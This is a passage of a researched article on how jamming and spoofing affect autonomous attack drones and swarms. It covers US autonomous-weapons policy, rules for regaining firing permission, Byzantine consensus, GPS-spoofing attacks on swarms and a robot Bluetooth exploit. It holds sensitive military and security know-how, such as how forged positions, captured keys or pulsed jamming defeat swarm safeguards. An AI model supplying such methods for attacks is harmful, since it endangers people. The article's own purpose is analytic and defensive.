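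| Return to base | Saves the drone for another flight | An armed drone flies back over its own side's troops | Protection from the attack, and perhaps a flight path that leads to the crew |
| Wait | Lets the mission resume after a short outage | The battery may run out, and the drone then falls with a live warhead | Time to escape, and a drone that is easier to shoot down |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | Completes the strike | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive | Little from jamming alone |
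| Select a new target | Allows strikes on moving targets that no operator can see | The drone may choose wrongly, and nobody can correct it | The power to decide when supervision ends, after which decoys may influence the choice |

Having drones return when they lose contact is usually safest for bystanders, but it gives the enemy the most reason to jam the command link, because one small jammer can then protect a headquarters. The enemy has much less reason to jam the link if a drone continues to its target anyway. If the drone selects a new target, jamming doesn't stop the attack either, but it cuts off the person who might have caught a mistake.

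A drone can return only if it can navigate to its base. An enemy who jams the command link and forges satellite navigation at the same time could bring the drone down somewhere else, which would fit Iran's disputed account of how it captured the RQ-170. Waiting for communications to resume can also cause problems, as it did when the US Navy's boats drifted during the Starlink outage.

A drone's response to losing contact can change during the flight. It might wait 30 seconds and then return if it loses contact before the crew approves a target, but continue if it loses contact afterwards. It could also vary its waiting time and route home, which would make its behaviour harder to exploit.

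### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Commentators often quote a clause on lost communications that is no longer in it. The clause comes from the original 2012 version. If communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft were not to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

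The 2023 definitions preserve much of the dropped clause's effect. They define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone that obeyed its crew while connected but chose its own targets when jammed would also have an autonomous mode. Three senior officials would normally have to approve the drone before formal development and again before it entered service. Some weapons are exempt, mostly supervised defensive ones, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy therefore allows a drone to select new targets after losing its link, but designers can't treat this as a minor fallback setting.

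Under the directive, a weapon may continue an attack already under way only if it can finish within a time, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed weapon can't obtain input, so it would have to stop. But the condition doesn't mention the communications link, so a jammed weapon that can still keep within the limits may finish the attack without further input.

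The directive clearly permits last-mile guidance, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon home in on a selected target as long as the operator decides what to attack. The operator may select a group instead of a single vehicle, but it has to be a particular group. An order to attack the tank column on the eastern road counts as selection by a person, whereas an order to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the machine.

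The directive is stricter about autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. Their design has to let the operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. The directive's definition of failure includes communications degradation, jamming and spoofing. Together, these definitions seem to require that the operator can stop the weapon while an enemy is jamming it. A ship's gun can meet this requirement through a cable to the operator's console, but a drone on a radio link would struggle to. The directive also exempts several kinds of defensive weapon from the senior review if an operator supervises them, so a drone that can't be stopped under jamming arguably shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

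None of this creates a general requirement for a working link. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person must assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. American policy thus rejects the critics' further premise, although they can reply that one decision before launch is too little control.

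The policy may be changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. In mid-August the Department of War's official index, *DoW Directives*, still listed the 2023 text without changes, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

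A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that rapidly updating the directive would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed people's ability to exercise judgment over force. For communications, the directive's most important sentence is the one requiring a weapon to stop or request input when it can't stay within its limits. Without that sentence, the directive would no longer specify what a jammed weapon should do when an attack goes wrong.

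CSIS wants to define "weapon system" more broadly, so that it covers the whole chain leading to a strike. Reviewers might then have to count a false report from a distant sensor as a failure of the weapon, even if the drone that carried out the strike worked perfectly.

### Does jamming push armies to remove the human?

Militaries have a reason to build weapons that need no communications link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or absent and existing systems might not work. It adds that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to some news reports.

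The Ukrainian figures give only a rough idea of how strong the incentive is, because they come from different people and cover different kinds of drone. By the estimates least favourable to autonomous navigation, 20 percent of drones reach their targets without it and 70 percent with it. At Jajcay's estimate of $500 a sortie, each drone that reaches its target costs $2,500 without the technology and about $710 with it, before paying for the equipment. The equipment would therefore pay for itself at any price up to $1,250 a drone. If the technology raises the success rate by only half as much, the limit is $625.

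However, the figures are about drones reaching targets, not choosing them. A drone can steer itself to a truck that a person has picked out. Armies have also responded to jamming in ways that keep the pilot connected, such as fibre-optic cables, relays and new frequencies.

The pressure to let a drone choose its own target is greatest when the link fails before anyone can see the target. An oil refinery doesn't move, so planners can select it days in advance. A mobile missile launcher 100 km behind the front may have moved since the last satellite picture. If no link reaches that far, the army has to let the drone choose or leave the launcher alone. A shortage of pilots adds to the pressure, because one operator can't watch many drones closely.

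A Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. If the map showed where the drone could attack, people chose the area and the drone chose the target within it. Even then, the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. A drone that works only one time in five can still succeed in a demonstration, and successes are more likely than failures to make the news. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for drones that select their own targets in Ukraine. The nearest figure is Ihor Matviyuk's remark that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage, but he was describing how well it finds targets, not how well it chooses among them.

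The evidence shows that jamming has led armies to automate the end of a drone's flight. There is much less evidence that it has led them to automate the choice of target, although Russia's V2U drone may be an exception.

### Carrying out a decision without making a new one

In last-mile guidance, the software steers but does not choose the target. The pilot chooses it beforehand and cannot reconsider once the link fails.

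How serious this loss is depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and the pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and get an order to the drone. Even with a perfect link, the pilot can't stop the attack in response to anything seen in the last 60 metres. If a jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the target, the last picture the pilot can act on comes from 360 metres away. The period in which the pilot can't react to anything new grows from 2 seconds to 12.

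A long-range drone that has lost its communications link is only partly comparable to an artillery shell, which also cannot be called back but spends much less time in flight. A shell fired at a target 20 km away lands in about a minute, and few people would say that artillery is out of human control. A drone that loses its link 50 km from the target while flying at 120 km an hour has another 25 minutes to fly, during which a bus full of civilians could stop there.

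A shell also lands near the point where the crew aimed it, whereas a drone follows whatever its software identifies as the target. If the pilot marks a truck that then passes behind trees, and a different truck comes out, the drone may follow the wrong one. It would then attack something that nobody chose, although its designers meant it only to carry out the pilot's decision. The designers can reduce this risk by making the drone abandon the attack if it loses sight of the target for more than a moment, but more attacks will then fail.

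Mines, which the directive does not cover, are an extreme case of acting on an old decision. Someone chooses where to put a mine, but years may pass before anyone sets it off, and the person who laid it has no say in who that is. This suggests that control is better measured by how much could have changed since a person last had an accurate view of the target than by whether a communications link exists.

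An accurate view matters because a drone can also carry out a bad decision. If a forged report led the crew to choose the farmhouse, a working video link might have given them a last chance to discover the mistake. Autonomy makes a drone less vulnerable to jamming, but it can make deception more damaging.

Jules Hurst, writing in a collection from the Modern War Institute, proposes that algorithms that identify objects should run unsupervised only if mistakes do little harm relative to the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk through control measures. A strike can't be reversed and may do great harm, so the case for letting a drone finish one alone depends heavily on the limits people set beforehand.

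### Commander's intent for machines

Armies have long had to plan for lost communications. Commanders explain an operation's purpose and desired result, known as the commander's intent, so that subordinates who lose contact can still make sensible decisions. Corbett's article *Commander's Intent for Machines*, in the same Modern War Institute collection, applies this idea to unmanned systems.

More recent work from the institute describes what such a machine would need. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who summarises this work in an article for the Modern War Institute, lists boundaries, limits on target recognition, rules for abandoning a mission, and conditions for continuing, changing route, waiting or attacking. For the imagined drone, the instructions might be:

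- Search this five-kilometre square for air-defence radars until 16:00.
- Do not attack anything within 500 metres of the hospital.
- If the link fails before the crew approves a target, search for another ten minutes and return.
- If the link fails after approval, finish the attack unless the camera loses the target.
- Abandon the attack if the estimated position error exceeds 50 metres.

These instructions leave the choice of target to the crew. Changing them only to let the drone attack any radar it recognises with high confidence would transfer that choice to the machine. An army can adopt commander's intent for machines under either arrangement, so adopting it does not determine how much a person controls.

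The name also suggests more understanding than the machine has. A lieutenant who knows the purpose is to protect a river crossing may realise that a radar on the far side of the square is no longer worth attacking. The drone has only a list of conditions and may fail when something happens that the list doesn't cover.

Some conditions also depend on information that an enemy can falsify. If forged satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by two kilometres, it can attack something two kilometres outside its boundary while calculating that it is still inside. The instruction about position error won't help if the drone underestimates the error. The time limit is more dependable, as long as the drone uses its own clock.

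### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens when communications or sensor readings recover. Commanders and operators hold the legal authority to attack, but the software has what Oktenli calls a permission state, the set of actions it may carry out without fresh human input. Well-designed software reduces this set when the link fails or the camera picture deteriorates. If the software restores permission as soon as it receives one clean position reading or the link briefly returns, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by pausing its jamming.

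Oktenli's rule is that a weapon should lose permission at once and regain it slowly. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, to stop machines from switching rapidly back and forth. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so small changes around 20 have no effect.

To apply the rule, designers specify the conditions that must hold before the weapon may take each kind of action. Navigating might require only a working camera, while attacking might also require a reliable position and a steady view of the target. If a required condition fails, the weapon immediately loses permission for the actions that depend on it. To regain permission, the weapon needs sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from the operator, or some combination of these.

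The restored permission holds only while the evidence that justified it still applies. The drone has to qualify again if it regains permission to attack one truck and then starts tracking another, or if an update replaces its recognition model. Oktenli also proposes that testers use pulsed interference to see whether a weapon regains permission too early, and that they record how its permissions change during the attack. The Pentagon already requires tests of degraded systems, but does not explicitly make this record a standard part of them.

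No single recovery period suits every weapon. A short-range defence facing many incoming missiles may need permission back in a fraction of a second, whereas a strike drone near civilians can wait much longer. Oktenli gives no test results, so the proposal still needs evidence that designers can find a workable period for each weapon.

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule could jam continuously and create an area where the weapon never fires. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full permission to attack doesn't defeat the jamming and only lets it attack on worse information. Designers can instead decide in advance what a degraded weapon may still do, such as navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or return. It might also be allowed to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

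This answer works well for a drone that can do something useful without firing, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because a drone that may only watch a missile launcher won't stop it from launching. Jamming provides only a limited sanctuary, however. A continuous jammer reveals its own position, and fibre-optic drones can attack it. Jamming also doesn't protect targets that the weapon can still identify well enough with its own sensors.

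### How many clean readings are enough?

To see the benefit of slow recovery, suppose each reading taken under interference has an independent 50% chance of looking clean. If one clean reading restores permission, the drone regains it after two readings on average.

Now suppose it needs several clean readings in a row. Let E(n) be the average number of readings needed to get n in a row. The drone first has to get n − 1 in a row, which takes E(n − 1) readings, and then take one more. Half the time that reading is clean and the drone has finished. Otherwise, it starts again from nothing and needs another E(n) readings on average. So:

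E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2

E(1) is 2, the next three values are 6, 14 and 30, and E(10) is 2,046. At ten readings a second, the average wait grows from a fifth of a second for one clean reading to nearly three and a half minutes for ten. Without interference, ten clean readings take one second.

The average can be misleading, because in a 30-second attack the drone takes 300 readings and still has about a 13 percent chance of getting ten clean ones in a row. If the interference is weaker and 90 percent of readings look clean, ten in a row take only about 19 readings on average, or two seconds. Interference also tends to come in bursts, so the readings may not be independent. An enemy who stops jamming for one second gives the drone all ten clean readings. Requiring readings to stay clean for longer than a typical pause would help, but the enemy can lengthen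 the pauses.

The rule also has a drawback that strengthens the sanctuary objection. An enemy who only wants to stop the drone from firing needs to spoil one reading in every ten. The drone then never regains permission, because it never gets more than nine clean readings in a row. The jammer has to transmit for only about a tenth of the time, which makes it harder to find than one that transmits continuously. Designers could tolerate an occasional bad reading by requiring only at least eight clean readings out of ten. But when each reading has a half chance of looking clean, this raises the chance that a given set of ten passes from about 0.1 percent to 5.5 percent.

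Counting readings measures how steady the signal is, so it gives no protection against a competent forger, who can make a false signal steady. Every forged position looks clean and agrees with the one before it, so the drone regains permission after exactly ten readings. If the false signal replaces the real one smoothly, the drone may never lose permission.

A drone can detect this kind of false signal only by comparing it with something the enemy hasn't also falsified. For example, it could compare its satellite position with one calculated from camera images and a stored map, and not attack if the two were more than 50 metres apart. But in fog or darkness, the images may not be good enough to calculate a position. The designer then has to choose between a drone that won't attack in those conditions and one that relies on a signal it can't check.

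## Swarms: machine-to-machine links and shared flaws

A drone that can't rely on its own satellite position could compare it with what nearby drones report. Drones that share information can also divide up a search, relay messages around a jammed area and take over the tasks of any that crash. But each drone then acts on data from other machines, and an enemy may have captured one of those machines or fed it false data.

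### Mass launches, shared operators and swarms

In a mass launch, many drones fly at once but exchange no data. If one detects that a target has moved, the rest still fly to the old position. Russia's large Shahed attacks are mostly of this kind, although Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says people routinely mislabel them as swarms.

One operator can also direct many drones through a single ground station. Software plans the routes and keeps the drones apart, but each drone may communicate only with the station. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this "single operator, multi-platform" operation, a term it says describes current technology better than "swarm".

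In a true swarm, the drones exchange messages and adjust to one another. If the enemy shoots one down, the others can divide its task among themselves without waiting for the operator.

| Arrangement | What the drones exchange | What one drone's false message can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass launch | Nothing | Nothing to the other drones |
| One operator, many drones | Nothing directly, only reports to the ground station | Mislead the operator or the planning software |
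| Swarm | Positions, sightings and tasks | Change what the other drones do |

Some systems fall in between. The mesh networks Russia has used since late 2025 relay an operator's messages from drone to drone. This is not coordination, but a captured drone could still drop messages, or alter them if nothing protects their contents.

### What exists in 2026

Ukraine has single operators controlling several drones at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), a November announcement, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that don't cross dangerously. The operator switches between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic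 warfare, which can't be quite right if the operator needs a link to fly the final minutes.

Software from the company Swarmer comes closer to a true swarm. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe linked drones whose software works out which of them is best placed to continue a mission, based on location, payload and chances of survival. A person confirms the target. Fink and Westlake, who help develop the software, say it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but RUSI reports that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Both statements can be true, because a mission the software "supported" may not have involved several drones cooperating.

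Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in 2025, in which 117 partly autonomous drones attacked Russian bombers, was closer to a mass launch. RUSI calls it "swarm-like".

American developers have demonstrated large groups of drones for a decade. RUSI mentions 50 drones under one ground station in 2015 and 100 small Perdix drones launched from an F-18 in 2016. A 2007 study had predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a more recent demonstration by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. The operator used the lead drone's camera to pick five spots on an old British tank, then pressed one button. Five drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk in place of explosives. The account doesn't make clear how much information the drones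 exchanged during the final run.

China's most spectacular public drone displays are poor evidence of military swarms. RUSI points out that fears of Chinese swarms sometimes draw on light shows, in which the drones follow preprogrammed paths. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, counts such shows as swarm demonstrations "in a sense", but the drones in them don't need to communicate with each other. The shows prove that Chinese firms can fly many drones at once, but not what the Chinese military has in service.

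### What the links add for an attacker

Fifty drones can form up to 1,225 linked pairs. Most of those links probably share the same flaws, but networking still gives attackers several kinds of opportunity that a mass launch of unconnected drones does not.

Each drone needs a radio to receive signals from its neighbours, and the same radio may accept an enemy's signals. The drone also has to transmit, which helps an enemy locate it. The Hoover essay regards jammed or false messages inside a largely autonomous swarm as a more serious concern than jammed links to a human controller, because the mission depends on the drones coordinating correctly. It recommends replacing radio with narrow beams of light, which are harder to intercept or jam. Some drones already carry optical equipment for links with the ground, but optical links between drones are at an early stage.

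An enemy who captures a drone can extract the keys stored on it. If all fifty drones share one secret key, the enemy can then forge messages on all 1,225 links. If every pair has its own key, each drone holds 49 of them, so one wreck exposes 4 percent of the links. Alternatively, each drone can sign its messages with its own private key and carry only the public keys of the others, as with software updates. The swarm still has to detect that a drone is missing and stop accepting its messages, and jamming can delay that detection.

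If a swarm lacks good authentication, an enemy can use a transmitter on the ground to pose as one or more new members, without capturing a drone. No one appears to have publicly documented this happening to a military swarm, but so few swarms are in use that the absence of cases means little.

### When one bad member matters

Suppose an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of compromising each of the 50 drones. The chance that all of them escape is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so the chance that the attacker compromises at least one is about 39 percent.

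The figure is the same for 50 drones with no links, so it is not in itself an argument against swarms. In both cases the attacker compromises half a drone per mission on average. But if the links let an attacker use one compromised drone to bring down the rest, the average loss rises to 0.39 × 50, or about 20 drones, about forty times as many.

Whether an attacker needs to control only one member of a swarm depends on what the others let it do. A drone that can give orders is far more dangerous in enemy hands than one that can only report what its camera shows. A designer can therefore let every drone report sightings but make the swarm accept a change of target only from the operator. False reports can still do harm if other drones act on them directly, for example by steering according to a neighbour's reported position.

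The Hoover essay suggests a simpler arrangement, in which one expensive drone directs many cheap ones that only receive orders. An enemy who captures a cheap drone gains little, because it can't send false reports to the others, but one who takes over the lead drone controls the whole swarm. The design therefore makes sense if the army can protect one machine much better than it can protect fifty.

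### Agreement when some members lie

A swarm often has to agree on a decision, such as which target to follow or when to turn back. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a group can agree when some members may send any message, including different messages to different members. They call such members Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals besieging a city with traitors among them. The mathematics is the same whether a member is broken or under an enemy's control, so this section calls both kinds "liars".

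Three drones can't reliably agree on an order if one of them sends false messages. Suppose a lead drone sends an order to drones B and C. B receives "attack", but C reports that the leader ordered "return". Either C's report is false or the leader sent two different orders, and B can't tell which. B has to follow the order it received directly, in case C's report is false. C has to do the same, for the same reason. A leader that sends conflicting orders can therefore make B attack while C returns.

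A fourth drone solves this. The three followers exchange the orders they received, and each acts on the majority. If one follower relays a false order, each of the other two still has two true copies and one false one. If the leader is the one sending false orders, all three followers relay what they received accurately, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

In general, a group of *n* members can tolerate *f* liars only if

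n ≥ 3f + 1

Under this limit, a group of ten drones can tolerate three that send false messages, and a group of 50 can tolerate 16. An enemy could exceed the limit by inventing members. If one transmitter posed as five extra drones in a group of ten reliable ones, the group would have 15 members but could tolerate only four sending false messages, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Agreement also takes many messages. In the original method, ten drones send 3,609 messages to agree on a single order if they must tolerate three drones that send false messages. Later methods need far fewer messages, but any extra traffic takes up radio capacity and makes the swarm easier to detect.

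The limit applies when a member can misreport what another sent. Signatures prevent this. If the leader signs contradictory orders, B and C can show each other the two signed copies and know the leader is lying. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures nobody can forge, the honest members can agree no matter how many members lie.

That result assumes each member has its own signature. If the whole swarm signs with one shared key, as MAVLink's method would allow, a captured drone can sign as any other, and the result no longer holds. The honest members also need a way to reach one another without going through a liar, which can still block signed messages even though it can't alter them.

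Machines can agree perfectly on an answer that is false. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, their method guarantees only that every machine uses that same value. They also recommend using several independent sensors.

### Discarding extreme values

The drones often need to agree on an approximate number, such as the distance to a target, and can do so by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. Plain averaging is easy to corrupt. Suppose a drone estimates the distance at 500 metres and its neighbours report 490, 495, 505, 510, 900 and 900, with both 900s deliberately false. The average of all seven values is about 614 metres.

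In resilient consensus, each drone discards extreme values before averaging the rest. To protect against *f* drones that send false values, it removes up to *f* of the highest values above its own and up to *f* of the lowest values below. With *f* = 2, the drone in the example drops both 900s, along with 490 and 495, which came from honest drones. The remaining values, 500, 505 and 510, average 505 metres. A less extreme false value, such as 508, might survive the cut but would do little damage. If the network is well enough connected, the final answer always stays between the lowest and highest starting values of the honest drones.

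A swarm can have plenty of links and still fail to agree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example that can be adapted to ten drones. The drones form two groups of five, and each drone is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group starts with a value of 100 metres and the other with 200. To guard against one drone sending false values, each drone discards the value from its most extreme neighbour, which is always its partner in the other group. The two groups therefore never agree, even though no drone has sent a false value.

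A network property called robustness prevents this. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The discard rule works if the network is (2*f* + 1)-robust and no honest drone has more than *f* liars among its neighbours. The network made up of two groups of five is only 1-robust, but protection against one liar requires a 3-robust network.

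Zhang and colleagues also prove that checking the robustness of an arbitrary network is extremely hard for a computer once the network is large. A moving swarm would have to repeat the check whenever its links changed. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, offer a condition that each robot can check for itself by counting neighbours. The honest robots are certain to agree if each always has at least

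f + n/2 neighbours (with n/2 rounded down)

Each drone in the two groups of five has five neighbours and would need six. If three of ten drones are liars, each drone needs eight of its nine possible neighbours. Lee and Panagou designed a controller that moves the robots to keep enough neighbours in range without collisions, and tested it in simulation. They assume that liars fly normally but send false values, and that each liar sends the same value to everyone, which radio broadcasting tends to ensure.

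A drone that needs eight of its nine possible links can lose only one. An enemy who has captured three drones and can also jam a few links may therefore remove the guarantee that the swarm will agree. The swarm might still agree, because the link requirement is sufficient but not always necessary. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) says more generally that the networks the discard rule requires may be hard to achieve in practice. Keeping every drone within range of nearly every other also stops the swarm from spreading out, which is often the reason for using one.

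### False reports that spread

In some designs, drones copy their neighbours' behaviour instead of averaging numbers. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model such a swarm mathematically in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*. Each drone observes whether a target is present, sometimes mistakenly, and reports to a central computer. Honest drones repeatedly switch to a neighbour's way of reporting, favouring neighbours that agree with the drones around them. Compromised drones reverse their reports with a fixed probability.

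In this model, false reports eventually take over the majority whenever that probability is above one half. The threshold doesn't depend on how many drones are compromised, probably because honest drones keep changing and compromised ones never do. Even a small compromised group can therefore convert the rest in time, though it would presumably take longer.

The usual defences then stop working. A majority vote gives the wrong answer because most reports are false. A reputation system gives more weight to drones that have agreed with past group decisions, so it starts to favour the drones sending false reports. Ren and colleagues propose that the central computer predict how far the false reports have spread and interpret each report accordingly. In their simulations, this method was nearly 100 percent accurate, and it stayed above 99 percent when the computer's assumptions were off by up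 to 20 percent.

The simulated attackers keep to one level of dishonesty, however, whereas a real enemy could behave honestly for an hour and then lie at the critical moment. The result also applies only to swarms that imitate, not to those that average. A simple precaution for both kinds of swarm is to have drones label what their own sensors detected and send it separately from what they received, so that one false sighting repeated by ten drones is not mistaken for ten separate sightings.

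### SwarmFuzz and the drone that didn't crash

None of these protections helps if an uncompromised drone receives a false position and passes it on. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) investigated whether spoofing one drone's satellite position could make a different drone crash. Fuzzing means testing a program with many inputs to find those that make it fail.

Drones in the tested swarms steer by adding up several velocities. One points towards the destination, another away from obstacles and other drones, and a third towards neighbours that are getting too far away. Suppose a drone approaches a tower. Avoidance pushes it to the right at 2 metres a second, and a neighbour on its left pulls it back at 1 metre a second, so it drifts right and misses the tower. If a false position makes that neighbour seem further away, the pull may grow to 2 metres a second. The two then cancel,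 and the drone flies straight into the tower.

The spoofed drone hits nothing, so investigators may examine the wrong machine. The false signals in the tests also introduced errors of only 5 and 10 metres, which most defences for single drones ignore because ordinary satellite navigation can be off by that much.

The original tool ran simulated missions with one obstacle about halfway along a route of roughly 230 metres. It looked for the drone with the most influence over the others, then searched for a spoofing attack on it that would cause a collision elsewhere. A newer tool, in Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, searches differently and also works on a second control method, which the original tool had failed to break. That method explores an area with 14 obstacles. Each figure below is the share of 100 missions in which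 the tool found a working attack:

| Tool and control method | False position off by | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, first method | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Original tool, first method | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Newer tool, first method | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Newer tool, first method | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Newer tool, second method | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
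| Newer tool, second method | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The original tool averaged 48.8 percent. The newer one averaged 60.2 percent on the first method and 86.5 percent on the second, where the drones also hit each other or got stuck.

These percentages don't measure an attacker's chances in the field, because the tool could replay the same mission until it found an attack that worked. A real attacker gets one try and doesn't know exactly where each drone will start. When Yao and colleagues chose the drones and the timing at random, they found a collision in only 8 percent of the five-drone missions with a 10-metre error, compared with 49 percent for the original tool. The simulations had no wind, the drones avoided collisions using satellite positions alone, and the researchers altered those positions in software instead of transmitting false signals. However, the first control method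 has flown 30 real drones, so the weakness was found in a method that works outside simulation.

Larger swarms did worse partly because they were more crowded. All the drones started within the same 50-metre range, whether there were five or fifteen. The search also has more pairs to try in a larger swarm. There are 210 ways to choose one drone to spoof and another to crash among fifteen drones, compared with 20 among five. The trend might not hold if larger swarms were more spread out.

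Encrypting the swarm's messages wouldn't prevent the attack, because the spoofed drone sends its false position through the proper channel. Yao and colleagues point out that agreement methods wouldn't help either, since every member receives the same false position and already agrees on it.

Drones could detect a false position by checking it against other data. *Graphic Neural Network Based GPS Spoofing Detection* proposes comparing the map of reported positions with the pattern of radio links, because a drone that reports a distant position but has a strong link to its neighbour is suspicious. A 5-metre error may hardly change that pattern. Measuring distances between drones would be more precise, but reported positions and pairwise distances alone don't reliably identify which drone's position is false, according to *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative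 UAV Swarm Formations* (2023). If two drones' reports don't fit the measured distance between them, one report is wrong, but the measurement doesn't show which. A camera that detects the tower would protect the drone directly, whatever its neighbours report.

### A thousand identical drones

Drones of one type run the same software, so a single flaw can cause a common-mode failure that compromises more than the 16 drones a swarm of 50 can tolerate. If each drone instead had an independent 1 percent chance of compromise, the chance of 17 or more being compromised would be less than one in a billion billion.

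Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. In one case, each has its own 1 percent chance of failing. In the other, there is a 1 percent chance that a single flaw disables every drone:

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

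A commander can plan for independent failures by sending 1,020 drones instead of 1,000, but extra drones of the same type are useless against the shared flaw. The average is also misleading if an enemy knows of such a flaw, because they would save it for the most important attack.

Like the Navy boats in the Starlink outage, drones can fail together without being linked to each other. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming brought down 46 drones.

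Scharre's (2016) *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, applies this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets and compares them with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. The damage a faulty weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it takes a person to step in. A weapon that waits for approval can be wrong once before someone notices, but one that doesn't wait might go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of its type have the same fault, they may all do so at once. Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side, and lists hacking among the possible causes.

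If a flaw makes a weapon attack the wrong target every 30 seconds and the operator needs two minutes to stop it, the weapon makes four wrong attacks. Five hundred weapons with the same flaw would make 2,000 in that time.

The argument is sound, but it addresses only how bad a failure could be and doesn't establish how likely one is. In the nearest real example, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but in separate incidents, so people had a chance to react between them. A one-way attack drone can also make only one wrong attack, which limits the damage each can do. Scharre's argument doesn't rely on links between weapons. Links could make a failure worse by delivering the same false message to every weapon within seconds, or help contain it by carrying an order to stop.

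Scharre's remedy is to have a person approve attacks wherever possible. That protection weakens as one operator handles more drones. An operator who approves an attack every ten minutes has time to study the situation, but may approve whatever the software suggests when 100 drones arrive together.

### Robots that could infect one another

In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could let an attack spread between robots without human help. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Owners set up the robots' Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and the flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control through this setup function. An infected robot could then search for other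 Unitree robots nearby and infect them.

The flaw combined several ordinary mistakes. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists keys built permanently into the software, weak checks on who was connecting, and unsafe handling of commands. All four models were vulnerable because they used related software. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in releasealert.dev's *Bin4ry/UniPwn*, traces that software to one original codebase.

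The researchers showed that one robot could infect another, but none of these accounts describes an infection spreading among robots in use. TechRadar notes that real spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots. The robots aren't a military swarm, although OODA Loop's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says some police departments use them.

Still, the case is useful because the entry point had nothing to do with coordination. A military designer might protect a swarm's messages thoroughly but forget the radio that technicians use to configure the drones. Bluetooth's short range would offer little protection in a warehouse or the back of a lorry, where drones are stored close together. If each infected drone infected one more every minute, the number infected could grow from one to more than 1,000 in ten minutes.

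Such flaws can also take a long time to fix. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two new ways to take over a version of the G1, one of them also starting over Bluetooth. No one had verified which software release, if any, fixed them.

### Spares, detours and mixed fleets

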